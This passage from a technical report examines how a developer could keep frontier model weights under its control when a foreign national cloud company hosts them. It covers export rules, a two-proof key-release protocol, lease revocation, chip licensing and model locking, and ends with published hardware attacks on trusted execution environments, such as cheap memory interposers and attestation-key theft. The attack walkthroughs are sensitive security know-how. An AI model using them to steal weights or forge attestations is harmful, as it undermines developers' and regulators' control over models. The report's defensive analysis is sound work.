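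In principle, exporters needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would by default deny applications for most countries. The rule made an exception for end users in a limited number of allied countries, according to Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls On Advanced Chips And AI Models* (2025). The national cloud company might have qualified for this exception, depending on its country and owners. The rule also covered weights trained abroad on chips subject to US controls, so even a Chinese company sending such weights to another company in China would have needed a US licence.

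Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that the same rule added security requirements for storing advanced chips. The rule also updated an authorisation under which approved data centres could receive chips. BIS gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year for three paragraphs of the data centre conditions. This part of the rule, which covered chips rather than model weights, combined approval of the recipient with conditions on its facilities.

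On 13 May 2025, two days before the main compliance date, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit agency, concluded that the rule would remain legally in effect until Commerce formally rescinded it. BIS had submitted a replacement for White House review in February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

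The rescission became formal on 19 November 2026, when a new rule took effect. The rule removed the classification for AI model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms. It also removed the country tiers and the special authorisation for data centres, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A US developer therefore no longer needs a licence under that classification to send its weights to the national cloud company. Other restrictions may still apply, and the government can also limit access to particular models, as it did in its June 2026 order against Anthropic.

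### Customer checks by compute providers

The November rule is mainly about remote access to chips. BIS (2026) said the rule should stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing chip restrictions. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A company counts as based there if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there.

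The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. An NVIDIA H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, so a company can't avoid the rule just by spreading a customer's work over several connected buildings.

Suppliers must now find out and record how a foreign data centre vets its customers, including whether restricted companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, according to National Law Review, that is a red flag the supplier must resolve before proceeding. Under the stricter reading in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the supplier is then presumed to know of a violation.

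The checks also extend beyond the direct customer, because the rule covers customers that train or provide models for restricted companies (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). If the national cloud company sells model access to a Chinese manufacturer's local subsidiary, the capacity behind that service may count towards the threshold. That capacity could be hard to measure, because a model usually serves many customers on the same chips.

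A data centre that exceeded the threshold before publication has 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. An existing data centre that later starts providing restricted access needs authorisation, even if its chips arrived legally and never move.

It is unclear whether BIS has the legal authority for all of this. WilmerHale points out that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its export regulations. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have expanded its authority, but Congress had not passed it. The rule is interim, and BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

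Even if the chip rule survives, it doesn't replace the deployer check, because a data centre can comply with the rule without having any right to serve the developer's model. The rule could lead the national cloud company to collect better customer records, which the developer could ask to see.

### What the deployer check cannot see

A front company, which hides the party it really acts for, can pass identity proofing with genuine documents. The company exists, pays its taxes and has a director with a valid passport and the authority to sign. Its documents may not reveal that the director takes instructions from someone else. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) recommends asking who ultimately benefits from the computing, not just who signed the contract. This is the right question, but the developer may have to rely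 on the company for the answer. An unusual source of funding or a business too small for the capacity it requests would be reason to investigate further.

A company can also change hands after the developer has approved it. Suppose the developer reviews ownership every 90 days and the key broker renews the lease every 24 hours. A buyer who takes over the day after a review could use the model for nearly three months, because the company's keys still work and the licence still lists the old owner. Shortening the lease to one hour wouldn't reveal the sale any sooner, but it would help the developer cut off access faster once it learned of the sale. To learn of it before the next review, the developer would need to monitor company registers or rely on the company to report it.

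Resale happens after both checks have passed, so the key broker can't detect it. The serving program could require a certificate from each customer, provided that someone other than the cloud company controls the list of approved customers. Even then, an approved hospital could submit an outsider's prompts with its own valid certificate.

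## How are the two checks joined so that neither alone unlocks the model?

The key broker has to evaluate the deployer check and the hardware check together and release a key only if both pass. If it evaluated them separately, an attacker could pass the deployer check with the company's credentials and the hardware check with a machine the company has never seen.

### Envelope encryption

With envelope encryption, the developer encrypts the weights with one key, K, and then encrypts K with another, the wrapping key. The wrapped copy of K can be stored next to the encrypted weights because only the key broker has the wrapping key. When a server needs the model, it sends the broker the wrapped copy, which is a few dozen bytes long, and the broker unwraps it without handling the terabyte of weights.

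Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, because a single leak could expose all of them. A developer with several hosting partners could therefore encrypt the weights with a different key for each one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also note that a cipher can safely encrypt only a limited amount of data with one key, and that weights are large enough for this limit to matter. AES-GCM, a widely used cipher, can encrypt at most about 69 GB in one message, so a developer using it would have to split a terabyte of weights into at least 15 pieces.

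### One launch, message by message

The exchange below is an illustration, not a published protocol. The hardware check follows the release steps in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, and this report adds the deployer's signature.

One of the national cloud company's servers has just restarted. The encrypted weights and the wrapped key are in the company's storage, and the key broker has a copy of the deployment licence.

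1. The serving program starts inside the server's trusted execution environment, opens an encrypted connection to the key broker and requests the model.
2. The broker replies with a nonce, N, as its challenge.
3. The program creates a temporary key pair with the public key P. The private key stays inside the trusted execution environment and disappears when the program stops.
4. The hardware signs N, P and its measurements. Intel's TDX leaves 64 bytes of the signed report for the program to fill, which is enough for a fingerprint of N and P together.
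5. The program sends N, P and the hardware's report to the company's signing service, which runs on a different machine. The service signs N and P together with the model's name and version, the approved chips and an expiry date.
6. The program sends both signed statements and the wrapped key to the broker.
7. The broker verifies everything, unwraps K, encrypts it to P and sends it back.
8. The program recovers K with its private key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto the GPUs.

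In short form:

```
hardware proof = Sign_chip(N, P, measurements)
deployer proof = Sign_company(N, P, model, chips, expiry)
release        = Encrypt_P(K), only if both proofs are valid
                 and contain the same N and the same P
```

In step 7, besides checking the licence and the revocation list, the broker confirms that the deployer proof is in date, that the chips that signed are among those named by the company and the licence, and that the wrapped key belongs to the model requested. It should also reject any machine running in debug mode. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a program can decrypt the weights while someone is debugging it, an attacker can probably decrypt them outside the protected environment.

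All the server's messages pass through the host machine, which the company controls, so the program must verify the broker's certificate in step 1. An impostor broker couldn't supply K, but it could supply a different key that decrypts the attacker's own file, and the server would then run an altered model. The program can prevent this by checking the encrypted file against the fingerprint in the licence.

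The company's signing service matters as much as the broker. If the signing key were on the server, an intruder who controlled the server could produce the deployer proof at any time. A separate service that signs every request is hardly better, because the intruder can send it one. The service should sign only for launches the company has planned, such as a restart in its maintenance schedule. In a dispute, the signed statement is also evidence that someone with the company's key requested this launch of this model.

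Someone who records the message in step 7 and steals the encrypted weights could keep both until a quantum computer can break the encryption. Corvex (2026), a company that rents out AI hardware, says its Secure Model Weights product protects this step with ML-KEM, an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. The company also says the temporary private key never leaves the GPU's protected memory.

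### Why both proofs must cover the same temporary key

If the hardware proof left out P, a dishonest company could take the weights. It starts an approved server, which signs the challenge and its own measurements. An employee creates a key pair on a laptop, and the company puts the laptop's public key in the deployer proof. Both proofs are genuine, so the broker encrypts K to the laptop. The company can now decrypt the weights there, even though the server's trusted execution environment worked as designed.

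If instead the deployer proof left out P, an outsider could use the model on his own server. He would need a genuine server running the approved software, and he would have to trick the national cloud company's signing service into signing the broker's challenge. He could then combine that signature with his own server's hardware proof, and the broker would send K to his server. He couldn't read the weights, but he could sell access to anyone, and the broker would record the launch as the company's.

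The list of approved chips would stop this outsider, since his server's chips aren't on it. But it wouldn't stop an intruder who can start programs on one of the company's own servers. He could start a second copy of the serving program on the same chips, connect it to his own customers and give it the approval that the company meant for the first copy. Including P in the deployer proof prevents this, because P is different for each launch and the proof then approves only one launch.

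An unfinished IETF draft suggests another way to connect attestation with ordinary credentials. A key broker or certificate service checks the attestation, and if the attestation passes, the server receives a normal identity document. Other systems handle only that document, so they don't have to change. The national cloud company could use this method by issuing server certificates only to machines that pass the hardware check, and the developer's broker would then check only the certificate. But the developer would be relying on the company to judge its own machines. To protect against a dishonest company, the developer or someone it trusts would have to run the certificate service.

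### One broker or two key holders

A single broker that verifies both proofs is simple, but an attacker then needs to compromise only that broker. An administrator who can edit its rules, for example, can remove both conditions at once. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, part of its reference architecture for deployments on customers' premises, lists a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the design doesn't stop.

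The developer could instead split K between two organisations, so that K = K1 XOR K2. XOR compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. If K1 is 0110 and K2 is 1101, K is 1011. The developer picks K1 at random and computes K2 from it. Someone who has only one share learns nothing about K, because every possible K remains equally likely. (A real key would have 256 bits, not four.)

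In the running case, the developer could hold K1 and check the deployer, while an independent inspection company holds K2 and checks the hardware. Each encrypts its share to P, and the serving program combines the two shares. An intruder at the inspection company gets only K2, and a bribed administrator at the developer's key service gets only K1.

Under this strict division of labour, the developer checks only the deployer proof, so it can't tell whether P came from protected hardware. A dishonest company could again use a laptop's public key and get K1 unprotected. It still couldn't read the weights, because the inspection company sends K2 only to keys that approved hardware has signed. But K1 is the same at every launch, so the dishonest company could save it and pass it to its servers after its licence ended. The inspection company, which checks only hardware, would keep supplying K2.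 If the dishonest company also bribed someone at the inspection company, it would have both shares and could read the weights.

Both holders should therefore verify both proofs before releasing their shares. This duplicates the work, and both holders must be available at every launch, but an attacker then has to corrupt both to get around the conditions. Two holders that share an administrator or a cloud account wouldn't give this protection.

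Splitting the key K protects it only until both shares are in the serving program's memory, so anyone who breaks into the trusted execution environment gets the whole key.

### Where the broker runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three locations for the key service, which differ mainly in who could release the key without meeting the conditions.

| Location | Who could bypass the conditions | Effect in the running case |
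| --- | --- | --- |
| The hosting cloud's own key service, in the model owner's account | The cloud company, or anyone who takes over the owner's administrator account | The national cloud company would control the service that checks it |
| A key service on the model owner's own machine, possibly in another cloud | The model owner's administrators, or an intruder with their access | The company would have to break into the developer's systems |
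| A key service inside the trusted execution environment that serves the model | Anyone who breaks that environment or plants code in the approved program | The company has the broker's hardware in its building |

The hosting cloud's key service is the most convenient option, because some of these services can already verify attestations, but it also requires the most trust in the host. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that the cloud company has physical and network access to the key service, so it could bypass the rules and decrypt the weights. This may be reasonable for a developer that already relies on a large cloud platform. It makes little sense when the host is the national cloud company, whose honesty is one of the things the broker is supposed to check.

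If the key service runs on the developer's own machine, the host has no part in deciding whether to release the key. An attacker can then no longer edit the rules through the cloud account, but an intruder with administrator access to the developer's machine still could. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore overstate the benefit when they say this setup eliminates the risk of an attacker editing the rules. The developer also has to build the service securely, protect its connection over the internet and verify attestations correctly, which the two companies describe as challenging engineering. A mistake in signature verification could let a malicious program pass as an approved one.

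Commercial services already support keeping keys away from the host. CoreWeave, a US cloud company, announced in October 2026 that customers could protect stored data with keys from their own key systems or from another cloud's key service. It also said that a key system could require valid attestation before releasing a secret. This suits a developer renting CoreWeave's machines. With the national cloud company, the developer would have to be the customer who holds the keys, because the company runs the machines.

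If the key service runs inside the trusted execution environment, K never exists outside protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read the RAND report's top two security levels as effectively requiring this. But some current systems have no permanent storage where the protected program can keep a key. The two companies suggest keeping the key in the encrypted memory of a program that runs continuously. This adds complexity, and the key is presumably lost if every copy of the program stops.

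For the national cloud company, this third location has two more drawbacks. A single successful attack on the hardware could expose both the broker and the model it guards. The company also controls the broker's network connection, so it could block notice that the developer had revoked its licence. The broker would have to require regular signed confirmation from the developer and fail closed without it.

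A broker on the developer's machine therefore seems to fit this case best, perhaps with a second key holder to guard against the developer's administrators. NVIDIA's design separates some of these duties. Its key-release authority controls the rules and approved measurements but doesn't administer the host by default, and the operator has no access to the keys.

### Leases, renewal and revocation

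The broker can't take K back after releasing it, so the serving program has to enforce the lease. The broker sends K with a signed expiry time, which the serving program checks before answering each request. The program needs a clock that the operator can't turn back, such as a protected counter in the processor or signed timestamps from the broker.

Before the lease runs out, the program requests a renewal. The broker sends a new challenge, the hardware and the company sign again, and the broker repeats its checks. If they pass, the broker returns a signed extension. It doesn't need to resend K, and the server doesn't need to reload the model. If no extension arrives in time, the program deletes K and the decrypted weights from CPU and GPU memory.

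Renewal strengthens the deployer check more than the hardware check. The broker can confirm that the company's licence is still valid, but the hardware may only repeat its startup measurements, which wouldn't reveal a later intrusion. A developer that wanted stronger evidence could require a restart every few renewals. This would return the machine to a freshly measured program but wouldn't fix the flaw that let an intruder in.

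A lease restricts the company only as long as the approved software enforces it. Attestation shows that the server loaded a program containing the deletion step, but not that the program has carried it out. An intruder who exploits a bug in the program can skip the deletion or copy K first. An operator who extracts K through a physical attack can decrypt the stored files on any machine, even after the lease expires. The developer could easily replace the wrapping key, but this wouldn't help against someone who already has K. Re-encrypting the weights with a new K would protect later copies, but not those the attacker has kept.

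The developer and the company therefore both care what the approved program does. The developer wants it to delete the key, and the company wants it to keep patients' prompts private. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting every party audit the source code. They add that a party building the final program alone could insert unaudited code. With a reproducible build, each side compiles the same source separately and compares the results, which should match exactly. The broker then accepts only the measurement they agree on.

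The developer can revoke the company's licence, a single chip or an approved measurement by removing it from the broker's rules. The change takes effect at the server's next lease renewal. If the server renewed a 24-hour lease at 9:00 and the developer revokes the licence at 10:00, the server can keep serving the model for another 23 hours. The broker can also send an immediate stop message, but the company controls the network and can block it. Shorter leases reduce this delay but make the service depend more on the broker.

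Revoking old measurements is easy to forget. Suppose the developer finds a bug that lets a user read the weights, and the company installs a corrected version of the program. If the broker still accepts the old measurement, an attacker can start the old version on a genuine server, get K and exploit the bug. The old version passes attestation because the server correctly reports software that the developer once approved. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack, where an enclave is a program in a trusted execution environment.

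They also suggest keeping the key service for especially risky models offline and connecting it only when a server needs to decrypt the weights. Daily leases make this harder because many servers would renew at different times, so the broker would have to be online for much of the day. Since a renewal doesn't release K again, a developer could hold K's wrapping key in an offline service for new launches and let a separate online service sign extensions.

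### Do published designs check the deployer?

The two-check standard requires a key service to withhold the key unless the organisation running the model has cryptographically proved its identity and permission. Three published designs apply this kind of check to the hardware, but rely largely on contracts and administration to check the deployer.

In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's June 2025 design, the protected program sends a signed attestation containing a temporary public key, which the key service uses to encrypt the key to the weights. This is the hardware half of the exchange above. The key service also restricts which accounts may call it, and the two companies discuss what happens if someone steals one of those accounts. But access to the service isn't a licence for a particular company to serve a particular model, and the release steps include no signature from the deployer. That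 omission is understandable because the design is meant to stop a cloud company or customer from reading the weights.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* (2025) describes exploratory work with the Tinfoil community on mutual attestation, which builds on this design and likewise does not check the company running the server.

NVIDIA's reference architecture comes closer to naming a deployer. In the version for Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, the *Trust & Threat Model* says the model provider "defines who may run" the models, and that the key-release authority gives keys only to workloads whose attestation matches the provider's policy. An attestation describes hardware and software, so something else would have to identify the deployer, such as a list of the customer's chips or an extra credential. The version for virtual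 machines bases the release policy on attestation alone.

NVIDIA claims that the provider "retains exclusive control of model weights" when the model runs on a customer's premises. Within the limits of its threat model, the design roughly aims to give the provider exclusive control over who can read the weights. But the claim is a poor description of who controls their use, because the customer decides which users to approve and what they may send to the model. The release process NVIDIA describes also doesn't establish that the customer still has the provider's permission.

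The design uses components from Fortanix, a security company. Fortanix (2026) has since announced plugins that release keys only after verifying that a workload is genuine, runs in a trusted execution environment and meets security policy. A model owner might be able to add a deployer's signature to such a policy, but the announcement doesn't describe verifying the companies that run the workloads.

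In September 2026, the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for setting the conditions under which a server may decrypt a model's weights. It is so far a developer preview. According to Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, the model's builder approves conditions that the receiving machines must meet, and can withdraw access later if those conditions change. OPAQUE's Imran Siddique describes the purpose as protecting "the model from the customer".

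A key broker starts the exchange by sending a single-use challenge. The CPU's attestation, and the GPU's where the builder requires it, tie together the challenge, the measurement of the running program and a transport key, which does the same job as P. The broker checks the certificates, signatures, revocation status and freshness, then encrypts the weights' key for that one launch. This protects well against someone substituting a laptop's key. But the exchange Help Net Security describes has no signature from the company hosting the model. The builder's signature shows who set the conditions, not who is asking for the key.

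OPAQUE supplies 91 tests with the standard, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10. The reference software passes them all, which is useful evidence that its code follows the protocol's rules, at least in the cases they cover. But the tests use made-up certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of GPUs, so a builder could pass every one on a laptop without any protected hardware. The public demonstration also runs the broker and the protected program in a single ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key.

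OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. This is better evidence that the protocol works with real hardware, but it is OPAQUE's own account, and it is unclear from the description whether the CPU and GPU checks ran together on one machine. The company also reports that two independent builds of its software kit produced identical output across 5,948 files. This helps users confirm that the distributed software matches its source code, but not that the source code is secure.

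Even a successful test on the national cloud company's own servers wouldn't help the broker detect an attestation signed with a stolen chip key, a limit Help Net Security singles out.

Any of these designs could add a deployer proof without much new cryptography. The broker would verify one more signature and check that it covers the same challenge and temporary key. Keeping the licence behind that signature accurate would probably be harder.

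If the broker accepts only chips enrolled in the national cloud company's buildings, the chip list indirectly identifies the deployer. That may be enough without a separate deployer signature while the company keeps control of its machines. After a sale or a break-in, requiring the signature would stop the next launch or renewal, unless the new controller had also obtained the company's signing key or persuaded its staff to sign.

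## Can the chip enforce permission instead of a key server?

A key broker protects only encrypted copies of the weights. A thief who takes an unencrypted copy from the developer's backups, or from a server that has already decrypted the model, can run it on any machine with enough memory without contacting the broker. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) points out that trusted execution environments secure the place where a model runs but not the model itself.

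Researchers have tried to close this gap by restricting either the chip or the model. Chip licensing makes a chip stop working without a valid licence, whatever model is on it. Model locking changes the weights so that they work only with a secret held by particular hardware.

### Licence, meter and throttle

Chip licensing is often called offline licensing, because the chip needs no network connection and its owner can bring the licence as a file. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a minimal version that a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update:

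1. A regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work.
2. When the chip starts, it confirms that the manufacturer signed its firmware and then looks for a licence. The licence must name this chip, carry a higher number than any licence the chip has used before, and have a valid signature.
3. The chip records the licence as used and adds the allowance to its meter.
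4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts until it finds another licence.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second would use that up in just under seven days.

The chip has to record used licences in memory that its owner can't rewrite. Petrie suggests using tiny fuses that the chip can burn but never restore, although a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each weekly licence burned one fuse, 100 fuses would run out in less than two years. To make them last five years, each licence would have to run for at least two and a half weeks, and a regulator that wanted to withdraw permission might have to wait that long for the current licence to expire. An owner could also save up licences and keep using the chip after the regulator stopped issuing them. To prevent this, the regulator could refuse to issue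 new licences until the chip provided signed evidence that it had used its old ones.

A licence can restrict a chip without stopping it completely. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe throttles that slow the whole chip or limit one function, such as moving data to and from memory. They cite Intel On Demand, which required customers to buy licences for certain chip functions, as a commercial precedent. But Intel was selling features to paying customers, while licensing for AI chips would have to withstand owners with a strong reason to break it. O'Gara and colleagues say research on such licensing is at an early stage.

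### What a chip can and can't measure

Besides clock cycles, a chip can count arithmetic operations, bytes moved through memory, traffic to other chips and energy used. O'Gara and colleagues note that modern GPUs already track many of these quantities. None of them identifies the model, since a chip would count the same number of bytes for a trillion stolen weights as for a trillion licensed ones. Traffic between chips doesn't even distinguish training from serving, because both can spread a large model over many GPUs.

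Petrie chose clock cycles partly because his design only needs to turn chips on or off. He thought this would make it simpler to build than NVIDIA's 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining, which had to distinguish mining from other work.

The licence also names a chip, not a company. The issuer can look up who owns the chip and refuse to renew the licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests doing this when a chip moves to a prohibited country or has links to a disallowed organisation. But if the national cloud company lent its licensed servers to someone else, the chips would keep working. And if the developer withdrew permission for its model, enforcing this through chip licences would require shutting down the servers for every other model and customer too.

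Chip licensing is also better suited to preventing unauthorised training than unauthorised serving. Petrie's design is vulnerable to physical attacks, but he argues that these may need expensive equipment and could be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. These obstacles are a reasonable defence against a company training a frontier model, but a thief who wants to run a stolen model may need only one server with eight GPUs. The thief could attack those eight chips or look for older ones that never received the licensing firmware.

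### Teaching the hardware to recognise a model

A chip can enforce permission to serve a particular model only if something identifies the model before it runs. In *AttestLLM* (2025), a design for phones and other personal devices, the developer hides a device-specific watermark in the weights. A trusted execution environment on the device checks for this watermark and blocks any model that doesn't have it.

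Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, could apply more elaborate rules in data centres. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding two components to each AI accelerator. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator's work and checks it against rules that authorised parties can update. A secure enclosure detects tampering and, in the stronger version, permanently disables the accelerator before an attacker can get around the rules. The guarantee processor could replace the accelerator's network card and so sit in the path of the data.

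With that access, the guarantee processor could fingerprint the weights as they load and compare the result with a signed list. Changing a single weight would be enough to evade a list of forbidden models, so the processor would have to refuse every model that isn't on an approved list. This would stop the thief, but a hospital would also need approval to run an open model or one it had trained itself. The guarantee processor still couldn't verify who owns the cloud company, so someone would have to perform the deployer check and sign the list accordingly.

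Petrie and Aarne also describe a simpler arrangement that might work on existing accelerators. The firmware requires a licence that must be renewed periodically, and the issuer renews it only after auditors receive evidence that the owner followed the rules. The national cloud company might have to show which models it served in the past month to keep its chips running the next month. An unauthorised model could run until the next audit, or longer if the company falsified the evidence.

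The full version is years away. Petrie and Aarne estimated that accelerators with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer starts work. If a manufacturer started at the end of 2026, that would be between late 2030 and late 2034. Adding the components to existing accelerators would be faster. The estimate covers only the development of frontier models, and old chips can remain good enough to serve a stolen model after they are no longer competitive for training a new one.

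### Locking the weights to the hardware

Model locking works the other way round. The chip runs anything, but the protected weights give useless answers on the wrong chip.

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (2024), Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues derived a secret number, or fingerprint, from a GPU's physical behaviour and used it to scramble a model's weights. In one version, the fingerprint determines how the weights are shuffled. An authorised machine measures its own fingerprint and reverses the shuffle when it loads the model.

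They tested this on ResNet18, a small image classifier, using pictures from ten categories. The locked model was 95.4% accurate with the right fingerprint, the same as the original, and 10% accurate with a wrong one, which is no better than guessing. Unlocking took between 0.3 and 2.7 seconds of processor time, depending on the scrambling method, and the model then ran at its normal speed. Unlocking time should grow in proportion to the number of weights. A trillion-parameter model is up to 100,000 times larger than ResNet18, so unlocking it with the same unoptimised code would take roughly 8 to 75 hours of processor time, which many processors could share.

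The more values the fingerprint could take, the longer the lock takes to break by guessing. Clifford and colleagues estimate that trying every value on the shuffled model would take 2.7 × 2ᵇ seconds, where b is the number of unpredictable bits in the fingerprint. One of their fingerprints counts the clock cycles a GPU needs to add numbers repeatedly, and has at most 20 such bits. Trying every value would then take at most about 33 days of processor time, or less than an hour on 1,000 processor cores. Guessing would take longer with a larger model, because the attacker has to run the model to check each guess. But the attacker may not need to guess. The RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000 gave identical cycle counts, so anyone who buys the right type of GPU can measure the fingerprint.

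A fingerprint based on the random state of a chip's memory at start-up can identify an individual chip, and can have more than 256 unpredictable bits, too many to guess. Locking the weights to this fingerprint would in effect encrypt them with a key that comes from the chip instead of a broker. The original gap would remain, because the machine decrypts the weights in memory when it loads them. A company that can read the memory can copy the unlocked model and run it anywhere. Clifford and colleagues exclude attackers with physical access to the authorised hardware, and they say that none of their mechanisms provides security on its own.

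They also tried a weaker lock that makes a model slow or inaccurate on hardware without a particular feature. Imitating the missing feature in software restored the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter language model but cut its speed roughly in half, a slowdown that someone with a stolen frontier model would gladly accept. Retraining also removed some of these locks. In one set of image models, about five passes through the training data restored most of the lost accuracy, while models locked with other settings never fully recovered.

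### A lock that stays on while the model runs

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLA*, avoid unlocking the weights in memory by adding a small circuit to the accelerator. The circuit shuffles some of the intermediate values in one layer of the model according to a secret key, and the published weights contain the reverse shuffle. Suppose h is the row of intermediate values, W the weights that multiply it, K the secret shuffle and Kᵀ its reverse:

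```
original model:         h W
published weights:      W' = Kᵀ W
accelerator with key:   (h K) W' = h K Kᵀ W = h W
any other chip:         h W' = h Kᵀ W
```

The two shuffles cancel out on the accelerator with the key, but on any other chip the values are paired with the wrong weights and the model's answers get worse. The full design also mixes the intermediate values before shuffling them, so that an attacker can't recover most of the model's performance by working out a few important parts of the key. Li and colleagues report that a 7,168-bit key adds less than 0.1% to computation, and that the design resists a broad range of attacks that compare the locked model's answers with those of a working one.

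A thief who copies the weights from this accelerator's memory gets only the locked version, W'. This is an improvement on unlocking at load time, but it depends on the key and the original weights both staying secret. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can't read the key out of the accelerator, which is a strong assumption when the attacker could be a national cloud company with the accelerator in its own building. The developer also applies the lock after training, so an unlocked original exists at some point. If the developer keeps an unencrypted backup of it, the thief from the start of this section can still steal it.

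Other ways of disguising weights have a poor record. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., 2026) and *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) describe attacks that broke several schemes for scrambling weights before passing them to an unprotected GPU. The attacks use the public model from which the protected one was adapted, so they don't directly apply to a frontier model with no public ancestor. They are still a reason to distrust a new scheme until outsiders have tried to break it.

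### Three places to enforce permission

| | Key broker | Chip licence | Locked model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protection of unencrypted copies | None | Only on chips that require a licence and don't have one | Only for copies that are still locked |
| Ability to tell deployers apart | Yes, if the broker requires a deployer proof | Only through records of who owns each chip | Only if each deployer's hardware has a different secret |
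| Readiness | Most parts exist; the deployer proof is a proposal | Proposed designs | Experiments; locks that stay on need a modified accelerator |
| A flaw in chips already sold | The broker can refuse those chips, but can't recall keys it has released | Owners may be able to run the chips without a licence until someone fixes or replaces them | Anyone who extracts the secret can use every copy locked with it |

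Model locking is not much closer to being ready for use than it was at the time of the first experiments. *Toward Deployable Hardware Roots of Trust for Edge AI* (2026) reports that there is still no protection that ties a model to one device, prevents copying and works on unmodified ordinary hardware.

A flaw in the hardware is hardest to contain under chip licensing, because the chip itself enforces the decision. If researchers find a way to bypass the meter, the manufacturer can release corrected firmware, but a dishonest owner has an incentive not to install it. Petrie warns that even one flawed release can remain usable indefinitely. A chip refuses firmware older than a stored minimum version, but an owner who never raised that minimum can install the flawed release at any time. A leaked signing key causes a similar problem, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware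 and chips without an update would keep accepting forged licences.

Firmware updates could not fix some flaws. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concludes that using chips' built-in security features to verify how owners use them still poses unsolved technical problems, and that insecure chips may need replacing. With a key broker, the developer can at least stop sending keys to a flawed chip the day it learns of the flaw.

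For the national cloud company, a chip licence couldn't replace the key broker, because it can't limit permission to one model. A locked model could work alongside the broker. The developer would lock the weights to the company's accelerators, encrypt the locked version and let the broker release the key as before. Someone who broke into the trusted execution environment would then get weights that run only on accelerators with the same secret. This works only if the weights stay locked in memory, so the company would need accelerators with a circuit like the one Li and colleagues designed.

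## What has it cost attackers to defeat each check?

In September 2026, researchers published an attack that forges the hardware check on up-to-date Intel servers with $159 of parts and one short visit to the machine. No comparable figure exists for the deployer check because developers don't yet issue the hosting licences described above. The closest evidence comes from stolen and fraudulent accounts at online AI services.

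### Circuit boards between the processor and its memory

A server keeps most of its working data in memory modules, which plug into slots on the motherboard. A trusted execution environment encrypts the data before it leaves the processor. An interposer is a small circuit board that fits between a module and its slot, where it can record or interfere with the encrypted traffic.

Interposers are a threat because chip makers gave up some security to protect more memory. Intel's earlier protection for personal computers covered at most 512 MB, while its server version covers up to a terabyte. To reach that size, Intel dropped two safeguards. The first was randomness in the encryption. The same data at the same memory address now always produces the same encrypted result, so an eavesdropper can recognise repeated values (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). The second was freshness, the ability to tell whether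 the data in memory is the latest version. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) compares such memory to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates, in which an old entry looks as valid as a new one.

For years, the main defence was the high cost of an attack. A 2020 research paper estimated that equipment for tapping server memory cost around $170,000. According to SecurityWeek, an attack called BadRAM broke AMD's protection in late 2024 with $10 of equipment, but Intel and AMD fixed that weakness in software.

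Two further attacks followed in the autumn of 2025, both on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory:

- Battering RAM came from the BadRAM team. According to KU Leuven, its interposer cost less than 50 euros and worked on both Intel and AMD servers. It gave the researchers access to memory protected by Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), which isolate a single program instead of a whole virtual machine.
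- WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only listened to the traffic. eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* puts its equipment at roughly $1,000. It extracted a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*.

The attestation key matters more than any one secret in memory, because whoever holds it can vouch for an unprotected machine.

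### TEE.fail and NVIDIA's attestation

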